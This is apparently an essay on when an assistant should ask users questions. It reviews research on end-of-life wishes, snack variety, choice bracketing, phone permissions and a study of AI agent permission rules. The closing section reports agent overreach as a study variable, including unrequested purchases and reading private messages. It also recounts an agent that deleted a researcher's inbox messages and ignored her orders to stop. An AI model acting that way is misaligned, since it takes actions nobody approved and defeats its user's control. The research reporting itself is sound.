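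A more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), came to a different conclusion. It covered 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes. Murali and colleagues think earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies in their review, the share of patients whose wishes had changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

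That last figure is weaker evidence of changed wishes than it looks, because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if her answer changed even once. Suppose patients' wishes never change, but one answer in ten is the opposite of what they want because they misread the question or tick the wrong box. If researchers ask twice, 18 per cent of patients will seem to have changed their minds. If they ask seven times, the most that any of these studies did, 52 per cent will, an average rise of about 7 points per extra round.

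Careless answers can't explain all the changes, though. In some of the studies, people who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and people who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch towards aggressive treatment. Murali and colleagues name projection bias as one explanation. The switch to wanting to die at home seems to come from being in a new state, and the switch towards aggressive treatment from missing information that a doctor could supply at any time.

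People also answer differently about their present health than about an imagined future. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a systematic review, reports that most patients with several illnesses were willing to have particular life-sustaining treatments in their present condition, but fewer were willing if they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. This could be projection, since people tend to underestimate how well they would adapt to a bad state. It could equally be good sense, because a ventilator offers less to someone who is dying anyway.

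In *Enough*, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider (2004) argue against living wills. For a living will to work, they say, people have to write one, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document then has to reach the hospital, and whoever decides there has to understand and follow it. They found the evidence discouraging at every step. Some of it came from Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001), who studied 401 older patients, each with a relative or friend chosen to decide for them. Relatives and friends who had read the patient's directive, or had discussed it with the patient, predicted the patient's wishes no better than those who had done neither. Fagerlin and Schneider wanted people to give up living wills and name someone to decide for them instead.

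Rebecca Sudore and Terri Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, kept the early conversation but changed its purpose to preparing patients and families for decisions they would make when the time came. The patient chooses someone to speak for her, thinks over what matters to her as her illness goes on, and says how much leeway that person has to depart from her stated wishes. Murali and colleagues make much the same recommendation, but in their own data patients' broad goals, such as living longer or being free of pain, changed about as often as their wishes about particular treatments. Talking about goals may still be better preparation than listing treatments.

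Defenders of living wills reply that many patients can't decide when the time comes. Maria Silveira, Scott Kim and Kenneth Langa (2010), in *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death*, studied 3,746 older Americans who had died. About 42 per cent had faced a treatment decision at the end of life, and 70 per cent of those could not make it themselves. Among those who couldn't decide but had a living will, 83 per cent of the patients who had asked for limited care got it, as did 97 per cent of those who had asked only to be kept comfortable. Relatives supplied this information after the death, and they may have remembered the wishes and the care as matching better than they did. Very few patients had asked for every possible treatment, so the study provides little evidence on whether doctors would have followed that instruction.

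Karen Detering and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial with 309 older hospital patients in Australia, in which trained staff helped half of them plan ahead. Among those who died within six months, doctors and family knew and followed the wishes of 25 out of 29 patients who had this help, compared with 8 out of 27 who did not. Both sides can cite this result, because the patients left instructions but staff also encouraged them to name a decision-maker and talk with their families, which is close to what Sudore and Fried recommended.

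Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the early answer with. If the patient is awake and clear-headed, the alternative to an old document is to ask her, and there is a strong case for following her present answer. If she is unconscious, the alternative is a relative's guess, and Ditto and colleagues found that these guesses are imperfect even when the relative has the document. A living will that is right about most wishes may therefore be a poor substitute for asking the patient but still a useful addition to a relative's guess. The research is also limited, since most studies of older people's wishes have followed white people living at home in North America or Europe, as *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes, and they rarely asked how people wanted decisions to be made.

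### Questions without hunger or pain

Most of what an assistant asks has little to do with any of these states. Hunger doesn't change which time zone someone uses to define a business day, how many suitcases the family is taking, whether they want seats together, or which car-hire firm they avoid. The studies of hunger and labour didn't test questions like these, and neither projection nor impatience gives a reason to expect different answers at noon than at breakfast. If answers to such questions do go wrong when the assistant asks early, vague wording or missing options are more likely causes than the few hours' delay.

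Projection bias matters when an answer depends on how the person will feel later, and she will feel different by then. Some of these choices can wait. The assistant doesn't need to know in March where the family will eat on their first evening. It can ask after they land, when they are hungry and about to eat. The choices about the dawn flight and the air conditioning can't wait, so the assistant has to help her imagine how she will feel. It might ask, "When you last had to get the children up before four, how was it?" Loewenstein and colleagues describe work in which healthy people predicted patients' quality of life more accurately after researchers prompted them to think about how people adapt. Attempts to make them think about the rest of a patient's life, beyond the illness, made their predictions worse. Nobody seems to have tested such prompts on travellers.

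The evidence for asking early, and keeping to the answer, comes from choices where the pleasure comes first and the downside later. For an assistant, these include food orders, late-night shopping and spending limits, along with the cheap flight that lands at 1:40, if paying less now feels like a pleasure. The evidence also covers things people do in anger. A user who is furious at eleven at night may tell the assistant to send a reply to her landlord. Like the hungry shopper, she expects to feel tomorrow as she does now, so asking her at the moment of choice is unreliable. If she told the assistant on a calmer day to hold angry messages until morning, it should hold this one and tell her so. If she didn't, the assistant can suggest waiting, and send the message if she insists.

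The research on living wills is most useful for the times when an assistant can't reach its user. If it finds two good fares while she is in a meeting, it has to rely on what she said at breakfast or on its own guess. Sudore and Fried's idea of leeway suggests that at breakfast it could ask both what she wants and how far it may depart from that, for example whether it may spend £50 more than she said to avoid a change of planes. Unlike the patient's relatives, it can usually book a fare that can be cancelled, then ask her after the meeting.

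## Answering many questions in one sitting

A user's family will eat seven dinners in Lisbon in August. The assistant can ask her in March to pick all seven restaurants, or it can ask her each afternoon of the trip where they should eat that evening. These plans differ in how far ahead she chooses and in how many choices she makes at once. Even if she made all the choices on a single March morning, her picks might depend on whether the assistant put all seven dinners on one screen or sent seven separate messages.

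Psychologists explain this with choice bracketing, the way people group the choices they face. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) defines broad bracketing as weighing the consequences of all one's choices together, and narrow bracketing as making each choice in isolation. Someone choosing seven dinners on one screen sees a plan for the week, so she may avoid naming the same restaurant twice. If she is asked in seven separate messages, she only has to say which restaurant she likes best, and that may be the same one every time. Broad bracketing generally leaves people better off, because they take all the consequences into account. But Read and colleagues also argue that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions, and this may apply to repeated choices of the same kind of thing.

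### Three snacks for three days

The best-known experiment on the subject comes from Itamar Simonson's *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990). People chose three snacks, one to eat on each of three days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose each snack on the day they ate it.

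In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated the experiment with 378 students, who chose among six snacks, such as Snickers bars and tortilla chips, for three weekly classes. Of the 56 students who chose everything in the first class, 25 picked three different snacks, compared with only 3 of the 41 who chose week by week. The researchers call this gap diversification bias. They think people who choose several things at once pick more variety than they will want when the time comes.

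Variety could also be sensible. Read and Loewenstein tested three innocent explanations by changing the procedure for some groups:

| Possible explanation | What the researchers changed | Students who picked three different snacks |
|---|---|---|
| Advance choosers aren't sure what they like | They tasted every snack before choosing | 22 of 48 |
| Advance choosers are curious about the other snacks | They knew they would get a sample of everything straight after choosing | 15 of 44 |
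| Week-by-week choosers want variety but lose track | They knew about all three choices and could see their earlier ones | 8 of 50 |

None of these changes made a significant difference. In the later classes, the researchers also asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of 84 students, 37 wanted to change at least once, and 31 of them would have ended up with less variety. With six snacks on offer, random changes would more often have added variety.

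Another group chose a snack for the first week and predicted what they would choose in the other two. They predicted less variety than the advance choosers picked, but more than the week-by-week choosers picked. They later chose about as much variety as they had predicted, although nobody reminded them of their predictions or required them to follow them. Read and Loewenstein suggest that the predictions had become plans. An assistant that asks "Where do you think you'll want to eat?" may therefore affect where the family eats, even if it treats the answer as a guess.

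### Why people plan for variety

Read and Loewenstein call one of their two explanations time contraction, which means treating a long gap as if it were short. Someone who has just eaten a Snickers bar may not want another, but she will a week later. A student choosing snacks for three weeks on one form may picture eating them in a row and expect to get tired of Snickers.

The order of students' snacks supports this. Among students who picked two of one kind and one of another, 65 per cent of those who chose in advance put the single one in the middle, as if they would need a break from their favourite. Only 28 per cent of those who chose week by week did so, and a random order would put it there a third of the time.

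The other explanation is bracketing. To test it separately from timing, Read and Loewenstein gave out sweets at two neighbouring houses on Halloween in 1993. Some children chose any two bars from stacks of Milky Way and Three Musketeers at one house, while others chose one bar at each house, less than a minute apart. All 13 children who chose two bars at one house took one of each, compared with 12 of the 25 who visited both houses.

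This study comes closest to showing the effect of batching alone, because the children in both conditions were equally hungry and equally far from eating the sweets. However, it was very small, and the two bars were similar. The children who visited both houses got different bars about half the time, so few of them can have had a strong favourite. A feeling that two things ought to differ can easily override a weak preference, but it would probably have less effect on a child who hated one of the bars.

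The size of the bracket also matters. Read and Loewenstein describe a study in which people imagined a week-long conference and decided in advance on which days to order a rich bread pudding. They ordered 2.3 puddings on average when all seven days were in one list, and 4 when the list separated weekdays from the weekend. People seem to allow themselves a certain number of treats per period without paying much attention to its length.

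### Whether the variety is a mistake

People who choose differently when making several choices at once aren't necessarily choosing badly. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, therefore measured how much people liked what they got. In one experiment, people made two choices between audio tracks and then heard the chosen tracks one after the other. Those who made both choices together were more likely to pick variety, but people liked the sets with little variety best. Low variety may not have caused the greater enjoyment, though, since people with a firm favourite may be more likely both to repeat it and to enjoy it.

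In the other experiment, people chose among three gambles with different chances of winning and different average payoffs. Those who made all their choices at once took far more gambles with low average payoffs and enjoyed themselves less. This is stronger evidence of a mistake, because variety meant giving up money.

Whether people enjoy variety also depends on how fast they consume things. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, had 106 people listen to nine songs. Some heard their favourite nine times, and others heard a mix of their top three. People preferred the mix when the songs played back to back, but preferred repeats of their favourite when there was a minute between songs.

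In another of their experiments, 70 students chose ten pieces of classical music, either all at the start or one at a time. Choosing all ten at the start led to more variety and less enjoyment, but only when there were two-minute breaks between the pieces. A third experiment, with photographs, suggests why. Students who planned a slideshow in advance chose the same amount of variety whether the photographs were shown back to back or 90 seconds apart. Those who chose as they went along picked less variety as the gap grew, and they enjoyed the photographs more.

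The day between dinners seems to favour returning to the restaurant the children liked on Monday, though we can't infer from a one-minute gap between songs how long people need between plates of grilled sardines. Galak and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which people ate the same pasta with curry sauce once a week for ten weeks and still grew tired of it. They also expect the bias to disappear where people have a strong habit or favourite, such as coffee at breakfast.

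Galak and colleagues report that in an earlier set of studies, people enjoyed repeating a favourite more than variety at the time, but remembered the variety more fondly. The user may be happiest each evening if all four dinners are at the same restaurant, but in September she may wish they had tried more places.

### Choosing a set without fixing the days

In the snack experiments, people who chose in advance also had to say which snack they would eat on which day. Someone who buys six yogurts on Saturday can choose one each morning, so a mixed supply protects her against not knowing what she will feel like on Wednesday. If people are used to shopping this way, they may choose variety out of habit in the experiments too, where the days are fixed and variety gives them no such protection.

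Fox and Semple (2024), in *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, modelled a shopper who first picks a set of products. Each time she takes one from the set, she weighs how much she would enjoy it now against the value of what would be left. From choice experiments and records of yogurt purchases, they conclude that people's choices fit this kind of planning for uncertain tastes, not diversification bias.

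The model also predicts that people who eat yogurt slowly will buy more variety, and the purchase records show that they do. Time contraction gives no reason to expect this, since slow eaters have the most time to regain their appetite for the same flavour. But earlier yogurt data fit both accounts. In *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference for Variety*, Simonson and Winer (1992) found that people who bought more pots at once were more likely to include flavours they didn't usually buy. They could have been insuring against a change in taste or overestimating how soon they would tire of their usual flavours, and purchase data don't show which pots went uneaten.

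The practical advice for the assistant is the same under both accounts. It can ask the user in March for a list of restaurants she likes the look of, without assigning them to evenings, and let the family pick from the list each day. If one restaurant has to be booked months ahead, the assistant can book it and leave the other evenings open.

The list should also repeat her favourites where possible, especially because she is choosing for four people. Read and Loewenstein mention a party where the host had bought several kinds of good beer. The guests quickly finished one kind, which was also the host's own favourite, and left the others.

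### Earlier answers and later ones

When people answer several questions in a row, each answer can affect the next. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, who found that random digits changed students' offers for wine and chocolates, also showed this with unpleasant noises. They asked people whether they would listen to a noise again for a small sum, 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. People then named the least they would accept for noises of various lengths. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, but those who had started with 50 cents asked for more throughout than those who had started with 10. A person's answers can therefore look consistent with one another while all of them depend on the first number she saw. This effect, like that of the random digits, may be fragile.

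Read and Loewenstein suspected something similar in their own snack experiment. They asked one group of students to imagine eating all three snacks immediately, and then to choose snacks for three separate weeks. They expected the contrast to remind students that they would have time between snacks, which would reduce variety. Instead, 27 of 52 picked three different snacks. The researchers think the students started from their varied first answer and didn't move far enough from it.

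An earlier question can also help. In another experiment, 122 students imagined choosing snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who answered the weekly question first wanted as much variety for the weeks as for the days. Those who answered the daily question first wanted clearly less variety for the weeks, presumably because they noticed how much longer a week is than a day. Question order had a similar effect when people imagined spending one weekend with friends and another with an aunt they disliked, six months apart. When people answered this question first, 75 per cent wanted to see the aunt before their friends, compared with only 39 per cent when it followed a question about visits one week apart.

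The order of decisions within a single purchase also matters. In *The effect of decision order on purchase quantity decisions*, Nowlis, Dhar and Simonson studied people who decided on one attribute at a time, such as flavour and then size. People chose more items, and more variety, when they started with the attribute for which they were less willing to accept a substitute.

Asking a set of questions can also lead to variety simply because more combinations of answers give a mixture than give the same thing every time. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* explains this with bouquets, but it also applies to dinners. Suppose the family can eat either fish or pizza on each of four evenings. If the user answers evening by evening, there are 16 possible sequences, and only two have the same food every night. If the assistant instead offers five ready-made plans, with zero to four fish dinners,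 two of the five have the same food every night. Someone answering at random would get a mixture 88 per cent of the time when choosing evening by evening and 60 per cent of the time when choosing a plan. The paper proposes that people with no strong preference are the most affected, partly because they take the options offered as a hint about what is normal.

Budgets raise the same problem. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way people group options affects how they divide money, because they tend to spread it across the groups they see. A form with boxes for flights, hotel, meals, museums and boat trips may lead the user to budget more for outings than one with boxes for flights, hotel and everything else. The assistant can reduce some of this effect by filling in typical prices and asking the user to adjust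 them, although she may then stay close to those prices.

### How many questions people will answer

People could also get bored and answer the last questions carelessly. Researchers who study choices among products or journeys often worry about this, because they may give each person a dozen or more choices in a row. Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly (1994) found that answers in one data set became more erratic as the questions went on. *Not Bored Yet* (2012), by Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Daly, examined more surveys and found no clear trend of this kind.

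Online shopping is a closer comparison with an assistant. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) paid crowd workers to find a product by answering questions. Each person read a product's description, which then disappeared. The system asked whether particular words were relevant to the product, and the person answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". After every answer, the system showed the 16 products it ranked most likely, and people could stop at any time.

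The researchers ran this in two ways. For 53 people, the system ignored their mistakes and always used the correct answer. For another 48, it used the answers they gave.

| | System used the correct answers | System used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |

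In the second group, wrong answers misdirected the system's search, so it took longer and more people gave up. An early mistake in a batch can therefore lead to more questions later if the assistant chooses its questions based on the user's answers.

The share of wrong answers stayed about the same from the beginning of a conversation to the end. This is evidence against fatigue, but it is weakened by the fact that tired people could leave before question 20. Most of the mistakes were on a few questions. For an assistant, rewriting a confusing question may do more good than removing two clear ones.

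A smaller test gave more encouraging results. Zou, Chen and Kanoulas (2020), in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, had 21 crowd workers answer similar questions. They answered 15 per product on average and got 1.5 per cent wrong. The right product was among the system's top five in 33 per cent of conversations after five questions, 85 per cent after ten and 91 per cent after twenty, so most of the benefit came in the first ten questions.

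These people were recalling facts about a product they had just read about, and in the larger study each question took them about seven seconds. The Lisbon user can say how many suitcases she is taking just as quickly, but deciding how much a late start is worth to her takes more thought. A fixed form also won't show her 16 new pictures after each answer. Ten or so quick questions are probably reasonable, and the hard ones should come early in case she stops.

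### One budget for flights, hotel and meals

Answering questions together helps most when the choices depend on one another. Despite their evidence about snacks, Read and Loewenstein think combined choices are better in most cases. Their examples include choosing a tie together with the jacket, and avoiding clam sauce on the pasta after clam chowder. On the trip, a flight that lands at 1:40 a.m. wastes most of the first night in the hotel, and a flat with a kitchen makes meals cheaper.

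Money connects all the choices. Suppose the family can spend £2,300 on flights, hotel and meals, and the user would value the more expensive version of each like this:

| | Cheaper | More expensive | Extra cost | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | £640 | £910 | £270 | £300 |
| Hotel, seven nights | £805 | £1,120 | £315 | £450 |
| Meals, seven days | £420 | £630 | £210 | £220 |

The cheaper versions come to £1,865, which leaves £435, enough for any one of the upgrades but not for two. If the assistant asks about flights first, she says yes, because the upgrade is worth £300 to her and costs £270. She then has £165 left and can't afford the better hotel, which is worth £450 to her and costs £315. Each answer was reasonable on its own, but the order of the questions left her £105 worse off than if she had chosen the hotel. She could have chosen it if she had seen all three choices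 together.

People often don't combine choices even when they can see them all. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) describes a way to test this without assuming much about people's tastes. The test checks whether a person behaves as if all the parts of a decision formed one large set of options (broad bracketing) or as if each part were the whole decision (narrow bracketing). The experiments covered risky investments, dividing money between people, and shopping. In the published version (2024), narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of participants and broad bracketing 13 per cent.

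The assistant should therefore do the adding up for the user. It could show her three complete trips, costing £2,135 with the late flight, £2,180 with the better hotel, and £2,075 with the better meals. It should give small regular amounts as totals too. Read and Loewenstein point out that television rental shops advertise weekly payments, and that $15 a week for 78 weeks comes to $1,170. Air conditioning at £15 a night is £105 for the week, a third of the cost of moving to the better hotel.

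When she compares complete trips, the assistant can also check her earlier answers. If she said that a late start mattered more than the hotel but then chooses the trip with the better hotel, the assistant can ask which answer to follow. If it had asked about flights in March and hotels in May, she might have contradicted herself without either of them noticing.

The only question about dinners that this batch needs to include is how much to spend on them. In March, the user can set aside £420 for the week's meals, and the family can choose a restaurant each evening. The assistant must then decide whether to remind them of £420 for the week or £60 a day. The bread pudding example is a reason to prefer the weekly figure, since people who divide a week into parts may allow themselves treats in every part.

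## Permission decisions made in advance and at the moment of use

To book the Lisbon flights, the assistant needs the user's bank card, the dates in her calendar and four passport numbers. It could ask for access to all of them when she installs it, ask for each one when it first needs it, or ask every time. She could also give it a standing rule, such as "Check with me before you spend anything." Phones and AI agents have used all of these methods, and researchers have compared some of them. Their studies are the closest there is to a direct test of whether people answer better in advance or at the moment of choice.

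| Method | When the person answers | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | Before using the app | Everything the app may ever do with the data |
| At first use | When the app first wants the data | That use and all later ones |
| At each use | Every time the app wants the data | That use only |
| Standing rule | Before an agent starts work | Every action of one kind |

Installation prompts and standing rules are up-front questions, while a prompt at each use is a situated one. A prompt at first use is a mixture, because the person answers it with the circumstances in front of her, but the phone then applies her answer to circumstances she hasn't seen.

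### Asking at installation

An app on a modern phone starts with few privileges and needs permission to read the phone owner's messages or location. Google's Android used to ask for every permission at installation. It listed what the app might do, and the owner could either accept the whole list or not install the app. Android stopped doing this with version 6.0, in October 2015.

Installation prompts failed partly because people paid them little attention. Research summarised in *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) found that few people read the permission lists and even fewer understood them. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) explains that the list stood between people and the app they wanted, so they had little reason to study it. It also looked nearly the same for every app and resembled the licence agreements that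 people routinely accept unread. Some people thought the app would have to ask again before using a permission, so they may have accepted things they would otherwise have refused.

Prompts at installation, like living wills, let people decide in advance about situations in which they won't be able to answer. Felt and colleagues give the example of a security app that deletes all the messages on a stolen phone. The owner has to give permission in advance, because the thief will have the phone when the app needs to delete the messages.

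### What phone owners wanted to block

In 2015, when most people still answered permission requests at installation, Wijesekera and colleagues studied what phone owners would have chosen if they had known what their apps were doing. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded each time an app used a permission and sometimes took a screenshot at that moment. At the end of the week, participants looked at the screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have prevented it, given the choice.

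The 36 participants would have blocked 35 per cent of the 423 accesses they saw in screenshots, and 30 participants would have blocked at least one. In about half of the cases they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the data. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed to know their location.

Participants gave these answers in hindsight, often while using a different app, and refusing had no consequences for them. If refusing had stopped the alarm clock from working, some of them might have given it their location.

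Asking people every time would avoid the hindsight, but it isn't practical. On each phone, apps obtained sensitive data such as locations and text messages about 5,100 times a day, or once every 17 seconds. About three quarters of all permission requests in the study came from apps that gave no visible sign of running, many of them while the screen was off. A prompt at those moments would lack context, even though it would appear exactly when the app requested the data.

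### Asking at first use

Android and Apple's iOS both later settled on asking the first time an app tries to access a particular kind of data, then applying the answer from then on. This gives the owner some context. For example, the reason a messaging app needs the microphone is clearer if the prompt appears just after she taps the button to dictate a message.

Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, tested how well that first answer represents later wishes. They gave 37 people modified phones for a week. Up to four times a day, the phone asked the participant to allow or deny something an app had recently tried to access. The phone enforced the answers in a way designed to avoid breaking the apps. For example, when a participant denied an app the microphone, the app received a recording of whale song.

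The researchers treated these answers as people's wishes. To score asking at first use, they compared each participant's first answer about a given app and kind of data with their later answers about the same pair. For the median participant, the first answer matched later ones 80 per cent of the time. Nearly two thirds of participants changed their answer at least once. Two thirds of the mismatches were privacy violations, where the first answer would have given an app data that the person later refused to share.

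They also built a model that predicted each answer from which app wanted the data, what kind of data it was, which app was on the screen, and whether the owner could see that the requesting app was running. The model started with answers from 131 people in an earlier study and adjusted to each owner through 12 prompts. The version that ran on the phones matched people's wishes 90 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 95 per cent, which comes from an analysis the researchers ran after the study with more computing power.

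The experiment shows that an answer to one situation often doesn't fit another, even for the same app and the same data. It doesn't show that answers given at the moment of use are better than answers given in advance, because the first answer was also given while the app was in use. It also can't show whether the later answers were better than the first, because it used the later answers as the standard.

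Some of the mismatches may also be noise, as with patients' wishes about their care. If one answer in ten were careless, two answers would disagree 18 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent in this study. A model that knew exactly what a participant wanted would then match only 90 per cent of her answers. The version on the phones did not do better than that, but the later analysis did, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all the mismatches.

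Refusals were also harder to predict than the overall accuracy suggests. Participants denied 24 per cent of the prompts, so a phone that allowed everything would have matched about 76 per cent of all the answers. A median accuracy of 80 per cent is therefore not a high score, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also calculated an F-score for refusals, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a method both catches most refusals and rarely predicts one where there was none. Asking at first use scored 0.45, the model on the phones 0.50 and the later analysis 0.51. Most of the improvement from using context was in predicting when people would say yes.

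In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people said which permissions they would have denied, but their answers had no effect on their apps. They denied permissions about two and a half times as often as people whose answers were enforced. Like answers about a hypothetical price, theirs didn't account for what they would have to give up.

Almost a third of participants also didn't know that their answer to a first-use prompt would apply to all later requests. One had "expected permissions to be for just that one use". These participants had answered a question about a particular situation, and the phone used their answer as a general rule.

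### When an explanation replaces the moment

A permission request that appears while someone is using an app comes later than one at launch and includes clues about why the app wants the data. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) separated the clues from the timing by adding a written explanation to some of the requests.

They first looked at what app developers do. Of the 2,569 permission requests they found in popular Android apps, 70 per cent appeared as soon as the app opened. Only 16 per cent came with an explanation, and about half of those explanations said little more than that the app needed the permission to work properly.

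For the experiment, the researchers built working mock-ups of 30 apps, each in four versions. The permission request appeared either at launch or when the app needed the data, and either with or without an explanation. Each explanation stated what the app required access to and the specific purpose, such as finding bus stops nearby. The 473 participants, recruited online, each tried four apps, one for each combination of timing and explanation. They had a goal in each app, such as holding a conference call with colleagues. After the request appeared, they said whether they would grant it, how well they understood its purpose, and how they felt about their decision.

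Both changes led people to say yes more often. The researchers estimated that people would grant 74 per cent of requests made at launch without an explanation, and 92 per cent of those made in context with one. The explanation had the larger effect.

People's ratings of their own decisions showed a different pattern. The table gives the estimated change on a seven-point scale, compared with a request made at launch without an explanation. The last row combines the separate effects and their interaction.

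| | Felt well informed | Understood the purpose | Felt satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| In context, no explanation | +0.30 | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| At launch, with explanation | +0.66 | +0.93 | +0.18 |
| In context, with explanation | +0.59 | +0.92 | +0.06 |

When permission requests came without an explanation, people who answered in context felt better informed than those who answered at launch. Timing made no significant difference when the requests included an explanation, and people who received a good explanation at launch felt better informed than those who were asked in context without one. Neither timing nor explanations changed how much control people felt they had.

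This weakens the claim that the timing itself improves answers. In this experiment, asking at the moment of use seems to have helped because people could see why the app requested the data, and one sentence could explain that in advance. An assistant that asks at breakfast for the family's passport numbers could do the same by adding "The airline needs these to issue the tickets, and I won't send them to anyone else."

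The request at launch came only a few taps before the alternative, however, so the experiment did not test questions people answer months ahead, or when they are hungry, tired or in pain. Participants also had no real data at risk. They had read a description of the app and answered questions about the permission before opening it, so even those who saw the request at launch knew roughly what to expect.

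People can also feel informed when they are not. When Elbitar and colleagues asked people what the explanation had said, 49 per cent of the replies were at least partly right and 45 per cent were unrelated to it. The researchers found the same effects of timing and explanation when they analysed only the people who had remembered at least one explanation. But 37 per cent of participants thought the explanation came from the phone's operating system, when the app's developer had supposedly written it. People who make that mistake may trust the explanation more than they should.

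The higher approval rate isn't evidence of better decisions either. Developers benefit when more people say yes, but whether those people benefit depends on what the app does with the data. After adjustment for other factors, people who granted a permission felt better informed than people who refused, but less satisfied and less in control.

### Rules for an AI agent

AI agents have made the choice between asking for permission in advance and at the moment of use more pressing, because one agent may send messages, spend money and delete files in the same afternoon. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared three ways to control such an agent in a study of 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry.

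Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day in which they sorted out their email, got to the airport and finished planning a trip. The agent tried to take the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks. These were phoning the airport to confirm the flight, buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, and reading the participant's bank transactions and private messages.

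One group approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group had help from a language model, which had judged every action before the study began. The model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day started. With no option preselected, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan had decided in advance which actions belonged to which category, so each rule covered the same actions for everyone. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

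| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions that ran, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules reduced the number of prompts, but they also blocked less overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked about 15 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules saved about 13 seconds compared with approving everything,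 which could easily be chance. In every group, more than nine in ten of the necessary actions still went ahead.

The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the moment of use. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask me first" for all four categories. In this group, 148 overreaching actions ran, 15 because a rule allowed them and 133 because the participant approved them when prompted.

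People may have avoided firm rules because the categories were too broad. Someone who wants the agent to book a taxi but not to buy insurance can't express that with one rule about money. Before the day began, all the participants had judged two examples from each category, and those in the rules group who judged the two differently usually went on to choose "ask me first" for that category. But this doesn't explain the rules about private information, where 23 of the 35 chose "ask me first". Neither action in that category was part of the task, so "never" would have stopped both without interfering with it, though participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules.

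It is less clear why people with rules approved so much more when a prompt appeared. Part of the gap is due to selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, which left more willing people to answer them. Selection can't explain the whole gap, though, because the figures for actions that ran include everyone. The agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules and 12 of the 34 who approved every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel already protected, but Yan's data can't confirm this, and participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

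The experiment also allows a comparison between early and late answers from the same people. Questions before the simulated day asked, for example, whether the agent should read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". In 56 cases, a person in the rules group answered "never" to a question like this, wrote the rule "ask me first", and then saw a prompt for the matching action. The person approved the action in 24 of those cases.

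They may have had a reason to reconsider once the trip was under way. But the early question included the fact that they hadn't asked for the action, while the later prompt described the action neutrally and left them to notice that it had nothing to do with their task. If that is why they changed their minds, their early answer was better informed, and the result fits with Elbitar and colleagues' finding that an explanation can matter more than the timing of the request.

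Whether the approvals were mistakes depends on the standard. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't require it, which is a reasonable test of whether an agent stays within its instructions but a poor test of what people want. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action separately, 30 let the agent phone the airport, and some of those who bought the insurance may have welcomed the suggestion.

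The study has other weaknesses. The day was fictional, so no one could lose money or privacy, and the session was short. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later added people only to the group with rules. The difference was similar among the first participants alone, at 25 percentage points, though only 16 of them were in the rules group. Because the three designs differed in several ways, the experiment can't isolate the effect of asking early.

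A rule set in advance also has to be applied to the actions it is meant to cover. Yan built a tool that uses a language model to sort an agent's functions into categories such as spending and deleting, and tested the effect of a user choosing "never" for one category at a time. The tool let through 14 per cent of the functions that the rule should have blocked, and blocked 4 per cent of those it should have let through. An instruction in ordinary language may offer even less protection. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and ignored her when she told it to stop.

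### Prompts that people approve unread

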